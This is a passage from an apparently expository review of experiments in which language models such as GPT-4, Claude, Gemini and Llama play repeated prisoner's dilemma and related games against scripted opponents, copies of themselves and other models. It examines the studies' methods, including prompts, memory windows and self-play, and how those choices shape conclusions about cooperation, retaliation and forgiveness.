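The other is the display of past rounds. Changing the units or putting the payoffs in words may alter a phrase in the record, but none of the checks listed in the article replaces the full record with a table, a summary or a short memory window. (A short window alone can make a grim trigger player appear to forgive, as the example of model X showed.) In all the listed checks, the old defection stays in the prompt, along with GPT-4's own defections, which accumulate as the game goes on. By round 8 the prompt contains six rounds in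 which GPT-4 defected and the other player cooperated, and a system trained to continue text might continue the pattern. The later defections would then be evidence of repetition more than of a lasting refusal to forgive, and either way they are not nine independent observations.

### Telling GPT-4 that players make mistakes

The same study provides the clearest evidence that GPT-4 isn't inherently unforgiving. Earlier experiments had found that people are more likely to forgive a defection when they know other players sometimes make mistakes. Akata and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same information, and it started cooperating again with the defect-once opponent. If it cooperated from round 3 to the end, its play would match tit-for-tat exactly, with a defection rate of 10% instead of 90%.

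There are two ways to interpret the change. The sentence about mistakes gives GPT-4 a reason to treat the first defection differently, since an accidental defection says little about what the opponent will do next. A sensible player would take that into account, and its strategy could be perfectly stable while its moves changed. Or the sentence could work as a hint about what the experimenter wants to see. A model trained to be helpful might pick up on such a hint whether or not it had reasoned about errors at all. The published result doesn't separate these explanations. (A useful control would be a sentence of similar tone that says nothing about mistakes.)

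On either interpretation, the claim should be stated with its conditions. In a ten-round game with a complete record and no mention of errors, the GPT-4 of 2023 cooperated with players that cooperated, and usually stopped for good soon after the other player's first defection. This is a real finding, but it is much narrower than "GPT-4 is unforgiving", because adding the fairly ordinary fact that other players can make mistakes was enough to reverse the behavior.

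### The prediction prompt

A second change to the prompt came from a different game, the Battle of the Sexes. Two players score only if they pick the same option, but each prefers a different one. One option gives the first player 10 points and the second player 7, and the other reverses the amounts. People often solve this by taking turns. When Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play against a script that alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, so the two matched in only half the rounds.

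GPT-4 had recognized the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the other player's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5. When they described the same game as one between two other players, it did so from round 3. They then had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own in each round, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting, and it began to alternate in round 5.

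This matters for the prisoner's dilemma because it shows that GPT-4 could work out the opponent's rule from a list of past rounds and still play as if it hadn't. From its moves alone, it would have seemed unable to see the pattern. Similarly, we can't tell from its nine defections against the defect-once opponent whether GPT-4 expected that player to defect again.

### GPT-4 against people

Akata and colleagues also recruited 195 people through the online platform Prolific. Everyone played ten rounds of each game. Some faced GPT-4 with the ordinary prompt, and the rest faced it with the prediction prompt. The researchers told participants that the opponent might be a person or an artificial agent, and asked them after each game which they thought it had been.

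In the prisoner's dilemma, the prediction prompt slightly increased how often both players cooperated. The Bayes factor was 6.5, meaning the data were 6.5 times as likely if the prompt made a difference as if it made none. Participants' average scores didn't change detectably (the Bayes factor was 0.2, which favours no difference by five to one). The effect was larger in the Battle of the Sexes, where people scored more against the version that predicted first and were more likely to think it was human.

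These results show that the prediction prompt can change how a game between GPT-4 and a person goes. They are weaker evidence about forgiveness, because joint cooperation depends on both players. A person who meets a more cooperative opponent will probably cooperate more in return, so the measure doesn't isolate GPT-4's own response to a defection. The researchers also didn't try the sentence about mistakes on this group. They chose the prediction prompt because it had changed the models' behaviour most reliably.

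### Later models

Pal and colleagues (January 2026) came closest to a replication on newer models. Their experiment measuring conditional cooperation rates didn't include a defect-once opponent, but the rates predict how a model would play against one. After the opponent defects in round 1, the model's cooperation rate after CD gives the chance that it cooperates in round 2. If it retaliates instead, its rate after DC determines how soon it returns to cooperation.

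At these rates, over ten rounds Llama 3.3 70B would cooperate 92% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 90%, GPT-5 81%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21% and GPT-4o 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 would defect once and then cooperate again. GPT-5 would also retaliate in round 2, but in each later round it would have a 54% chance of resuming cooperation, and it would then keep cooperating. Only GPT-4o would repeat GPT-4's moves exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro would come close, since it hardly ever returns to cooperation after defecting against a cooperator.

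These predictions come from separate answers to single prompts, and the conditions differ from those GPT-4 faced. The payoffs were 3, 0, 5 and 1, the prompt didn't say how many rounds there would be, and it described only the previous round. Because GPT-4o saw only one round, its result is harder to call unforgiving. When told that it had defected and the other agent had cooperated, it defected again in all fifty trials, although the prompt mentioned no defection by the other agent. It could have been responding to an earlier defection that the prompt didn't show, as grim trigger would, or just taking 5 points instead of 3.

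GPT-4o also didn't share GPT-4's reaction to an uncertain ending. When Pal and colleagues stated a probability that the game would stop, GPT-4o still cooperated at the start and after mutual cooperation. Its strategy fell between grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Those two rules make the same moves against an opponent that defects once, so the prediction for that opponent would barely change.

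When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Think about fair outcomes" to the prompt, all five models moved towards the pattern that Claude Sonnet 4 had shown without any instruction, which was to retaliate after being the only one to cooperate and to cooperate after any other outcome. GPT-4o, which had come closest to GPT-4's unforgiving play, changed about as readily as GPT-4 had.

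## What do tests against scripted opponents show about cooperation and retaliation?

In tests against scripted opponents, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tolerated occasional defections, while most newer models answered nearly every defection with one of their own. The newer models differ much more in how reliably they return cooperation than in how reliably they retaliate. The scripts may explain part of the difference between the older and newer models, because the opponents that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 faced never reacted to the model's moves.

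### Opponents that defect at random

The best-known claim of unusually cooperative play comes from Fontana and colleagues, who concluded that language models cooperate at least as much as a typical person. They tested Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in 100-round games against an opponent that defected at random. They kept the probability of defection fixed within each game and varied it between games. In the prompt, they told the model to get as many points as possible in the long run and listed only the ten most recent rounds.

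Opponents of this kind separate the standard strategies well if the experimenter looks at the whole range of defection rates. These are the cooperation rates to expect over 100 rounds from players that remember the entire game:

| Tested strategy | Opponent defects in 100% of rounds | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1% | 41% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Grim trigger | 1% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 100% |
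| Win-stay, lose-shift | 50% | 50% | 51% | 52% | 100% |

Only tit-for-tat's cooperation rate follows the opponent's across the whole range.

Llama 2 matched none of these rows. It cooperated in close to 0% of rounds when the opponent defected at least 60% of the time. Its cooperation rose steeply as the opponent defected less, especially between defection rates of 40% and 30%. Below 30%, its moves most resembled those of a player that always cooperates. GPT-3.5's cooperation changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with opponents that defected more than half the time, and it didn't cooperate in every round even with one that never defected.

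The threshold near 30% is how often the opponent defects. In their review of earlier work, Pal and colleagues write that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fail to retaliate even when the opponent *cooperates* less than 30% of the time. That reverses the result, since Llama 2 defected in nearly every round against opponents that cooperated that rarely.

Llama 3 cooperated in nearly all rounds with the opponent that never defected, and in fewer than 30% of rounds with every opponent that ever did. This pattern looks like grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the opponent first defects and then always defects. A statistical comparison by Fontana and colleagues, which estimates how well each known strategy explains a series of moves, also matched Llama 3 to grim trigger at every defection rate. They call its approach exploitative, but that seems to fit the results less well. A player that wants to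 exploit others should defect most readily against a constant cooperator, and Llama 3 hardly defected against that opponent.

### What an opponent that never reacts leaves out

A random opponent neither rewards cooperation nor punishes defection. Suppose it defects with probability *d* and the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating then earns 3(1 − *d*) points per round on average, and defecting earns 5(1 − *d*) + *d*. The difference is 2 − *d*, so defecting earns between 1 and 2 points more in every round and does not reduce later payoffs. A player that knew this and cared only about its score would defect in all 100 rounds, whatever the value of *d*.

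A player that doesn't know its moves have no effect on a scripted opponent has to work this out from past rounds. Until then, cooperating may be sensible because the opponent might reciprocate. When Llama 2 keeps cooperating with an opponent that defects in two rounds out of ten, the test can't show whether it is willing to give up points or has failed to notice that its own moves make no difference.

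The term "forgiveness" also fits a random opponent badly. In their measure of forgiveness, Fontana and colleagues count a penalty whenever the opponent "sought forgiveness by cooperating" and the model kept defecting. But when a random opponent cooperates after defecting, it does so by chance. Its moves don't depend on the model's, so forgiving it doesn't lead to lasting cooperation and retaliating doesn't deter it.

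Random opponents do have the advantage that every model faces the same mixture of moves, however it plays, and that a long game contains many defections to respond to. The study's most interesting negative result depends on this, because it found no defection rate at which any of the three models was reluctant to defect first, quick to retaliate and ready to forgive all at once. Tit-for-tat would have shown all three traits against the same opponents.

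### Did the models understand the game?

A model may play strangely because it has a strange strategy or because it misread the prompt. Fontana and colleagues checked for misreading with unusual care. They had the models play three 100-round games against opponents that chose each move by coin flip, and asked them factual questions in every round. The questions covered the rules (such as the lowest payoff a player can get in one round), particular past rounds, and totals (such as how often a player had cooperated so far). The models answered most questions correctly between 80% and 100% of the time.

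An earlier version of the prompt didn't include running totals, so Llama 2 had to add up the points itself and often got them wrong. Once the researchers put the totals in the prompt, its answers became almost perfect. This makes the remaining results easier to trust, but it shows only that Llama 2 could find totals it was given. A correct answer doesn't show that a model uses the information when it chooses a move, as GPT-4's play in the Battle of the Sexes illustrated.

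### The ten-round window

The researchers chose the ten-round memory window after testing several lengths against an opponent that always defects. They reasoned that a model that had seen enough of this opponent's moves should defect too, because no other response makes sense.

Against an opponent that defected in every round, Llama 2 switched to consistent defection after roughly 5 to 10 rounds when its prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and it stayed there. With the full record, it made the same switch at first but soon began to cooperate more, and after round 50 it cooperated fully. Its cooperation rate over the whole game must therefore have been at least about 50% with the full record, compared with a few percent with the ten-round window. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 prefers positive options to negative ones and has trouble extracting useful information from long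 prompts. The length of the window made no difference to how much Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated, though GPT-3.5 took much longer than the others to settle on defection.

A short window is reasonable, since a prompt the model can't handle reveals little about its strategy, but the researchers picked the window that produced the behaviour they expected and then measured behaviour with it. The finding that Llama 2 defects against hostile opponents therefore applies to prompts that show ten rounds. Because the researchers compared windows only against the constant defector, we don't know whether the threshold near 30% would also appear with the full record.

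If a model needs 5 to 10 rounds to settle, a ten-round game mostly measures its behavior while it is still adjusting.

### Nicer than which humans?

Fontana and colleagues compared the models they tested with results from published experiments in which people played other people. Their own study had no human participants, and the comparison is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

In the human experiments, two conditions discouraged cooperation: a low chance that the game would continue, and a large gap between the payoff for exploiting the other player and the payoff for mutual cooperation. Between 70% and 90% of people's strategies in such games resembled always defect. For the models, the discouraging condition was an opponent that defected often. Defecting because the game will probably end soon is different from defecting because the opponent has defected 60% of the time.

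The researchers counted the models as more cooperative than people under discouraging conditions because the models' play resembled the "grim trigger" strategy rather than "always defect". But against an opponent that defects in 60% of rounds, the two strategies are nearly identical, since "grim trigger" cooperates in about two rounds out of a hundred and "always defect" cooperates in none.

The comparison with people looks better for games that favor cooperation. People in long games with a small temptation to defect tended to play tit-for-tat or grim trigger, both of which retaliate, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 came closest to the strategy of always cooperating. But people might also let some defections pass against an opponent that defected at random in a fifth of rounds. Finding out whether the models are nicer than humans would require testing people with the same opponents, payoffs and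 instructions.

### Opponents that react

A reactive script chooses its next move based on what the model has done. Tit-for-tat is the simplest example. In an early study of GPT-3.5, *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) had the model play six rounds against four partners: a constant cooperator, a constant defector, tit-for-tat, and a version of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round, often called suspicious tit-for-tat.

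The four partners form two pairs. The constant cooperator and tit-for-tat make the same moves until the model defects, so any later difference between those games comes from how the partner reacts. Likewise, the constant defector and suspicious tit-for-tat both defect first and differ only after the model cooperates.

Phelps and Russell mainly wanted to know whether GPT-3.5 could act out a description. They wrote fifteen role prompts, such as a selfless philanthropist and a ruthless equities trader, and combined each with thirty random variations in wording and labels. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, cooperation was highest with the altruistic roles, followed by the cooperative, neutral, selfish and competitive ones, and the model responded to its partner's behaviour when it had an altruistic or cooperative role. Phelps and Russell themselves report only "some evidence" of conditional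 reciprocity for the cooperative roles in the repeated game.

Instructions still matter this much in newer models. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always, whatever had happened in the previous round. Llama 3.3 70B switched to grim trigger. Fontana and colleagues and Phelps and Russell included a similar goal in their standard prompts, but Pal and colleagues said only that the final reward was the total number of points in their baseline prompt. A single sentence about the goal can therefore cause differences between the studies.

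### One defection, two opponents

Pal and colleagues didn't use scripted opponents, but the conditional cooperation rates they measured can predict how each model would fare against any script. Here are the expected cooperation rates over ten rounds, assuming that the model responds only to the previous round:

| Model | Always defects | Defects once, then always cooperates | Defects once, then copies (suspicious tit-for-tat) | Flips a coin |
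|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 92% | 77% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 90% | 50% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 81% | 44% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 21% | 27% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The middle two columns show how the game changes when the opponent reacts to retaliation. Both opponents defect in round 1, and Claude Sonnet 4 retaliates in round 2. The opponent that defects only once ignores the retaliation, so Claude returns to cooperation and both players cooperate to the end. Suspicious tit-for-tat copies the retaliation in round 3, just as Claude cooperates again, and the two take turns defecting until the game ends.

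Retaliation can also slightly lower a player's score. Claude would earn 25 points against suspicious tit-for-tat, while a player that let the first defection pass would earn 27. Tests against a script that never reacts can't reveal this weakness. Llama 3.3 70B is better at escaping the cycle of retaliation because it lets about a quarter of the defections against it pass.

The ranking of the models also changes with the opponent. Llama 3.3 70B ranks first against every opponent in the table except the constant defector, against which it ranks third. Gemini 2.5 Pro would cooperate more with a constant defector than with a player that defects once and then cooperates for nine rounds. This is because it keeps exploiting a cooperative opponent but may try cooperating again after mutual defection.

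Pal and colleagues computed tournaments among the strategies they had inferred, one for each of fifteen variations of the prompt and payoffs. Claude's strategy won twelve of the fifteen when each strategy also played a copy of itself, and eleven when it didn't. GPT-4o's won none. This is good evidence that retaliating once and then cooperating again works among these five models, which seldom defect first. It is weaker evidence for how this would work in a field that includes constant defectors or other hostile strategies.

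Payoffs can also change how a model plays. The researchers kept the reward for mutual cooperation at 10 points and raised the extra gain from defecting in steps. Claude followed the same forgiving rule as long as the game remained a prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5 followed a similarly forgiving rule when the gain was low, but defected almost constantly when it was very high. A test against scripts with a single set of payoffs would not show this difference.

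### Thirteen scripts and nine frontier models

Affonso ran the largest test with reactive scripts, using thirteen scripts for the prisoner's dilemma. Three never react: the constant cooperator, the constant defector and the coin-flipper. The other ten include grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and several relatives of tit-for-tat, such as one that forgives 10% of defections and one that cooperates if the model has cooperated more than half the time. Two of the ten do the opposite of the model's last move, so they punish cooperation and reward defection. Low cooperation with those two is weak evidence that a model is uncooperative.

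Nine frontier models played only against scripts, so they are easier to compare with each other than with the rest. Their cooperation rates across the ten cooperation games were as follows:

| Model | All rounds | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
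| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |

All nine models retaliated against at least 90% of defections. They differ mainly in the middle column, where the values range from 34.0% to 92.8% and put the models in the same order as their overall cooperation. Of all 25 models in the study, 20 cooperated less than 10% of the time after a defection. Similarly, Pal and colleagues found that four of five models defected every time the opponent had just exploited them.

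The choice of scripts also affects how cooperation changes between rounds. All four Claude models in the table cooperated in every first round but in only 67% to 71% of second rounds. Three of the thirteen scripts open with a defection, and the coin-flipper does so half the time. If the rest open with cooperation, about 27% of opening moves are defections, and a model that retaliates at once would cooperate in about 73% of second rounds. Immediate retaliation against this set of scripts would therefore produce a drop close to the one observed. The comparison is approximate because the published rates include games other than the prisoner's dilemma.

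### Do scripts give every model the same test?

Affonso gives the usual argument for scripted opponents, that they behave identically with every model. That is true of a constant cooperator or a constant defector. A reactive script follows the same rule with every model, but its moves depend on what the model plays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 each played 90 games against scripts. Across the first nine rounds of these games, the scripts defected 27% of the time against Sonnet and 47% of the time against GPT-5.3, because GPT-5.3 defected more and many of the scripts answered defection with defection.

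Overall cooperation rates therefore exaggerate some differences between models even when every model faces the same scripts.

The ranking changes again in the last round. Affonso told the models how many rounds each game would have, and most games had ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds but in no tenth rounds, making it no more cooperative at the end than GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model overall. GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, going from 55.6% to 56.9%.

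Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, citing their frequent mentions of fairness, but concedes that they may simply not apply endgame reasoning to decisions about cooperation. Opus 4.6's results fit this simpler explanation equally well, because a model that responds to the opponent's previous move and ignores the round number would also show no change between rounds 9 and 10. These estimates come from a single run of each combination of model, game and script.

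### Two opposite portraits of Llama 3.3 70B

Llama 3.3 70B showed opposite patterns in the two 2026 studies. Affonso found that it cooperated 14.3% of the time after the opponent cooperated and 22.2% after the opponent defected. He calls this pattern anti-reciprocal and describes it as a "strategic personality" that rewards defection. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, the model cooperated 98% to 100% of the time after the opponent cooperated, and much less often after a defection.

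The studies differ in many ways. Pal and colleagues described only the previous round, left the length of the game open and used settings that make a model's answers fairly predictable. Affonso showed the full record, announced the number of rounds and allowed much more randomness. The full record and announced length can't fully explain the different results, because Llama cooperated in every round when Pal and colleagues ran ten-round games with both. However, all its opponents in those games were also cooperative.

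Affonso's rates also combine results from the prisoner's dilemma with those from other games, such as sharing a common resource, and he shuffled the order of the options before every round. In an example in his supplement, the letter for cooperation changes from one round to the next. If that happened within a game, a record of letters would be hard for any model to follow, and a weaker one might answer almost at random. Nobody has run Llama in both set-ups and changed one feature at a time, so it is too early to call it anti-reciprocal.

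### An opponent that changes its strategy

Each script described so far follows one rule for the whole game. An experimenter can also change the rule partway through to see how quickly a model adjusts.

A quick adjustment doesn't prove that the model has detected a change in the opponent's strategy. Suppose the opponent cooperates for 25 rounds and then always defects. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift all defect in the round after the first defection, though none of them tracks whether the opponent has changed strategy. The opposite change is more informative because the three rules respond differently. If a constant defector becomes a constant cooperator, tit-for-tat cooperates again one round later and grim trigger never does. Win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation for good if it defected in the last round before the change, and defects for good if it cooperated in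 that round.

As part of a tournament against 240 known strategies, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested how models respond when an opponent switches from cooperation to defection. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. After the switch, the models' cooperation rate immediately dropped by about 20%, then slowly recovered. They suggest that the models keep cooperating at first and gradually learn to defect, but that would produce a slow decline, not a sudden drop followed by a rise.

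The study also compared the models with ten people. The models took 3.7 rounds to adjust to a switch, and the people took 5.4. The abstract describes the models as matching or surpassing human adaptability, but the list of contributions describes them as worse. The text also states that people cooperated more after the switch, but the reported rates are 62.3% for people and 66.8% for models facing the same kind of opponent.

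The payoffs are puzzling too. Against opponents that didn't switch, the models reportedly cooperated in 81.4% of their moves and earned 4.25 points. If 4.25 is an average per round, it's impossible, because with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that cooperates that often can average at most 3.37. Singh and colleagues also don't name the models they tested. The experiment is worth repeating, but until then its results shouldn't count for much.

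### Would a model recognise tit-for-tat?

Many textbooks and articles describe tit-for-tat, so a language model's training data almost certainly includes it. A model that identified the script could recall the best reply, and its moves would then reflect what it had learned about the opponent more than any general tendency to cooperate. In a ten-round game with a known end, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, whereas the best reply to a constant cooperator is to defect in every round.

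None of these studies tested whether models recognise their opponents. A model can't tell tit-for-tat, grim trigger and the constant cooperator apart until it defects, because all three cooperate until then. The frontier Claude models cooperated fully with the constant cooperator, so they either didn't identify it or identified it and didn't take advantage of it.

Recognising the *game* is much easier. Singh and colleagues told their models that they were playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma and called the moves "cooperate" and "defect". Neutral labels make the game harder to recognise, though the payoffs alone may be enough to identify it. In Affonso's study, GPT-5 Nano used the word "equilibrium" 2.7 times per thousand words of reasoning even though the options were labelled with meaningless letters.

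That study could also supply some evidence about whether models recognise their opponents. Affonso collected more than half a million passages of reasoning and counted how often each model used certain terms, including "tit-for-tat", but his supplement doesn't report the frequency of that term. A simple first check would be to compare how often it appears in games against tit-for-tat and in games against less famous scripts, though a model can recognise an opponent without naming it.

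Pal and colleagues also tested whether the models' own strategies only repeat the literature. Researchers have written much more about players that look back one round than about players that look back two, so a model that only repeats the literature should do worse with two-round histories. With these longer histories, the strategies of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still sustained full cooperation with a copy of themselves, and no opponent could gain by exploiting them. The strategies of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B didn't meet that standard, although they had met it with one-round histories in a game without a fixed end.

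A more practical objection is that few real partners behave exactly like scripts. The simple strategies that Fontana and colleagues listed describe most human play in earlier experiments, but people also make mistakes, whereas most of Affonso's scripts follow their rules without error. A model that retaliates against every defection by such a script might be more patient with a partner that could have defected by mistake, as GPT-4's response to the sentence about mistakes suggests.

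## What changes when the opponent is a copy of the model, another model, or is only described as such?

Changing the opponent can affect a model both through the opponent's moves, which usually differ, and through the prompt, which may describe the opponent differently. For example, replacing a tit-for-tat script with a second copy of the model changes the moves the model responds to. If the prompt also says the opponent is a copy, the model's first move may change before the opponent has done anything.

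In many self-play tests, using a copy as the opponent changes the moves the model faces but not the description of its opponent. In a sample prompt, Affonso calls the opponent "another player", which could mean a script, a copy or another company's model. Results from such a prompt show how a model plays against something that behaves like itself, but not how it plays against an opponent it believes is a copy.

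### Why two copies settle into one pattern

In self-play, both players have the same probability of cooperating in round 1 and the same four conditional cooperation rates. Suppose a model cooperates in round 1 in 80% of games and then follows grim trigger. If two copies choose independently, both cooperate in round 1 in 64% of games and keep cooperating to the end. In the other 36%, at least one copy defects in round 1, and both defect from round 2 onwards. Over many long games, the average cooperation rate is therefore near 64%, although the rate in each game is close to either 100% or 0%.

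Tit-for-tat is less extreme. With the same 80% chance of cooperating in the first round, two copies cooperate throughout in 64% of games, defect throughout in 4%, and take turns defecting in the remaining 32%. Their average cooperation rate is 80%.

These figures hold only if the copies choose independently, which they may not. Both read nearly the same prompt, so anything in it that leads one copy to defect will probably lead the other to as well. If the order of the options caused all of the opening defections in the grim trigger example, the copies would cooperate throughout in 80% of games and defect throughout in 20%.

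Two copies of a model make the same move in every round if the experimenter always takes the model's most probable answer, as Akata and colleagues did, and gives both copies identical prompts. They make the same first move, so they read the same record in round 2, and so on. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection can occur, so the experimenter never sees how the model reacts to being exploited. Even a model that ignores the game can seem to have reached an agreement with its copy. For example, the small models that Akata and colleagues left out tended to pick whichever option came first. Two copies of such a model would cooperate almost always if cooperation were listed first and almost never if it were listed second.

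Self-play also hides how much a model can gain by exploiting trusting opponents, because one copy's loss offsets the other's gain in their average score. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the copies average 3 points each in a round when both cooperate, 2.5 when only one defects, and 1 when both defect.

### The same models in self-play and cross-play

The games that Akata and colleagues ran allow a direct comparison. These are the defection rates of the three models that ever defected:

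| Model | Against itself | Average against the four other models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 37.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 10% | 55% |
| Claude 2 | 90% | 90% |

When GPT-4 played itself, neither copy defected, so it had nothing to retaliate against. Text-davinci-003 defected most against players that never defected, but its own copy defected at least once. Judged by self-play alone, text-davinci-003 would seem cooperative. Each pairing has only ten moves, so the sizes of these differences are rough, but some behaviour clearly appeared only against other opponents.

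Playing against a different model doesn't always change how much a model cooperates. In the games of at least ten rounds that Pal and colleagues ran, the models cooperated as fully with each other as with copies of themselves. If neither player defects first, two different models keep cooperating just as consistently as two copies do.

Affonso's study contains a much larger set of cross-play games. Sixteen of his 25 models played each other and themselves, five times in each game. Because self-play was included, all sixteen faced the same set of opponents, so their results can be compared fairly directly. For example, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time.

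Comparing a model in the group with one outside it has the same weakness as comparing Claude Opus with Haiku. Within the group, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at a similar rate to Gemini 3 Flash, which Affonso takes as confirmation that the rise extends beyond the Flash models. But Gemini 3 Pro played only scripts, and it returned cooperation less often than Gemini 3 Flash, so their cooperation rates would probably have differed against the same opponents.

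### Tournaments with a changing field

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put models into mixed groups of players and varied how soon each match was likely to end. The models made 31,949 moves across seven tournaments. Six tournaments started with 24 players: two copies each of ten scripts, one Google model and one OpenAI model. In each of five phases, every player played every other, then high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them, so the mix of opponents changed during each tournament.

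The seventh tournament started with four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a "Bayesian" script. That script estimates which of four simple strategies it is facing and plays the best reply. At the start, 11 of a Gemini player's 19 opponents were language models, compared with 3 of 23 in the other tournaments.

The prompt gave the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), the chance that the match would end after each round, and up to 20 past moves. It told the model to maximise its total score and to explain its reasoning before choosing. It gave no information about who the opponent was. The newer models cooperated at these rates:

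| Field | Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly scripts | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | – |
| Mostly scripts | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | – |
| Mostly scripts | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | – |
| Mostly scripts, with a random player put back in each phase | 10% | 84.4% | 87.3% | – |
| Mostly language models | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

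Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as ruthless and adaptable, and GPT-4o mini as trusting to the point of self-destruction. The most dramatic evidence for both descriptions comes from the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, where Gemini almost stopped cooperating and took over most of the field, while GPT-4o mini disappeared after the second phase.

Gemini's change makes sense if the goal is to score points. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile only if the match has at least a 50% chance of continuing, and here the chance was 25%.

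Short matches explain GPT-4o mini's rise to 95.7% cooperation more simply than growing trust does. When three matches in four end after the first round, the average match lasts only 1.33 rounds, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before any opponent can provoke the model. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that its strategy collapsed into "pure, unconditional cooperation", but after being exploited it cooperated only 16.7% of the time, almost the same as its 15.5% and 18.5% in the longer games. The model failed to change its opening move when matches became short.

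Selection complicates the Gemini result too. By the last phase, 16 of the 24 players were Gemini copies and the other eight were suspicious tit-for-tat scripts, which open with defection. Each Gemini player faced 15 copies of itself among its 23 opponents, up from one in the first phase. The test had changed from play against scripts to mostly self-play, and nearly every pair of copies defected from the start.

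### Did Gemini recognise other language models?

Gemini cooperated more in the field made up mostly of models, and Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that it plays nicely once it realises that its opponents are "not simple automatons". The conditional cooperation rates offer a way to test this:

| Model and field (10% chance of ending) | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly scripts | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
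| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly models | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, mostly scripts | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, mostly models | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, mostly models | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

Gemini's overall cooperation rate of 92.5% implies that about 92% of its moves among the models followed mutual cooperation. Had it responded to those histories at the rates it showed among the scripts, it would have cooperated between 91% and 93% of the time. Almost all of the rise from 85.2% can therefore come from meeting fewer defections. This calculation leaves out opening moves, but Gemini couldn't have adapted those to the field because the prompt for round 1 contained no past moves. The rationales that Payne and Alloui-Cros print include guesses about the opponent, such as Gemini's observation that one script alternated between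 its moves, but no guess that the opponent is a language model.

GPT-4o mini was more forgiving toward models than toward scripts. After being exploited, it cooperated three times as often with models. One possible reason is that the rate combines different histories. A model that reads up to 20 past moves may forgive an isolated defection but punish the fifth in a row, and both cases count as "after CD". Claude 3 Haiku appeared the most forgiving of the three, but that result comes entirely from games against models, where GPT-4o mini was also most forgiving. We don't know how Claude 3 Haiku would have treated the scripts.

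The table also shows how long two copies would take to recover from a defection. Assume that each copy keeps these rates, looks back only one round and chooses independently. The averages for the field made up mostly of models are then:

| Model | Rounds of mutual cooperation before someone defects | Rounds from a one-sided defection back to mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 49 |
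| GPT-4o mini | 125 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39 | 3 |

A match with a 10% chance of ending after each round lasts about ten rounds, so most self-play matches that open with mutual cooperation would never include a defection, and the three models would look alike. In the rare matches where cooperation broke down, two Gemini copies would probably still be defecting at the end, while two Claude copies would soon be cooperating again. The first column is sensitive to tiny differences between rates near 100%, but the second shows a real difference in how the models play after a defection.

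Gemini's games against grim trigger show how damaging such a breakdown can be. Grim trigger never defects first, yet it ended up defecting in 30% of rounds, so Gemini must have started every breakdown. These were only 20 matches of random length, and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored more points per match against the same script while cooperating slightly less. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each combination of model generation and chance of a match ending only once. Their nearly 32,000 moves are weaker evidence than that number suggests, because early luck can change which opponents survive and so affect everything measured later in the tournament.

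### Populations of a single model

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, extended self-play from a pair to a group by running all the players in a population on the same model. They used the donor game, in which one player gives up resources so that another gains. The game is a standard way to study indirect reciprocity, where people help those who have helped others.

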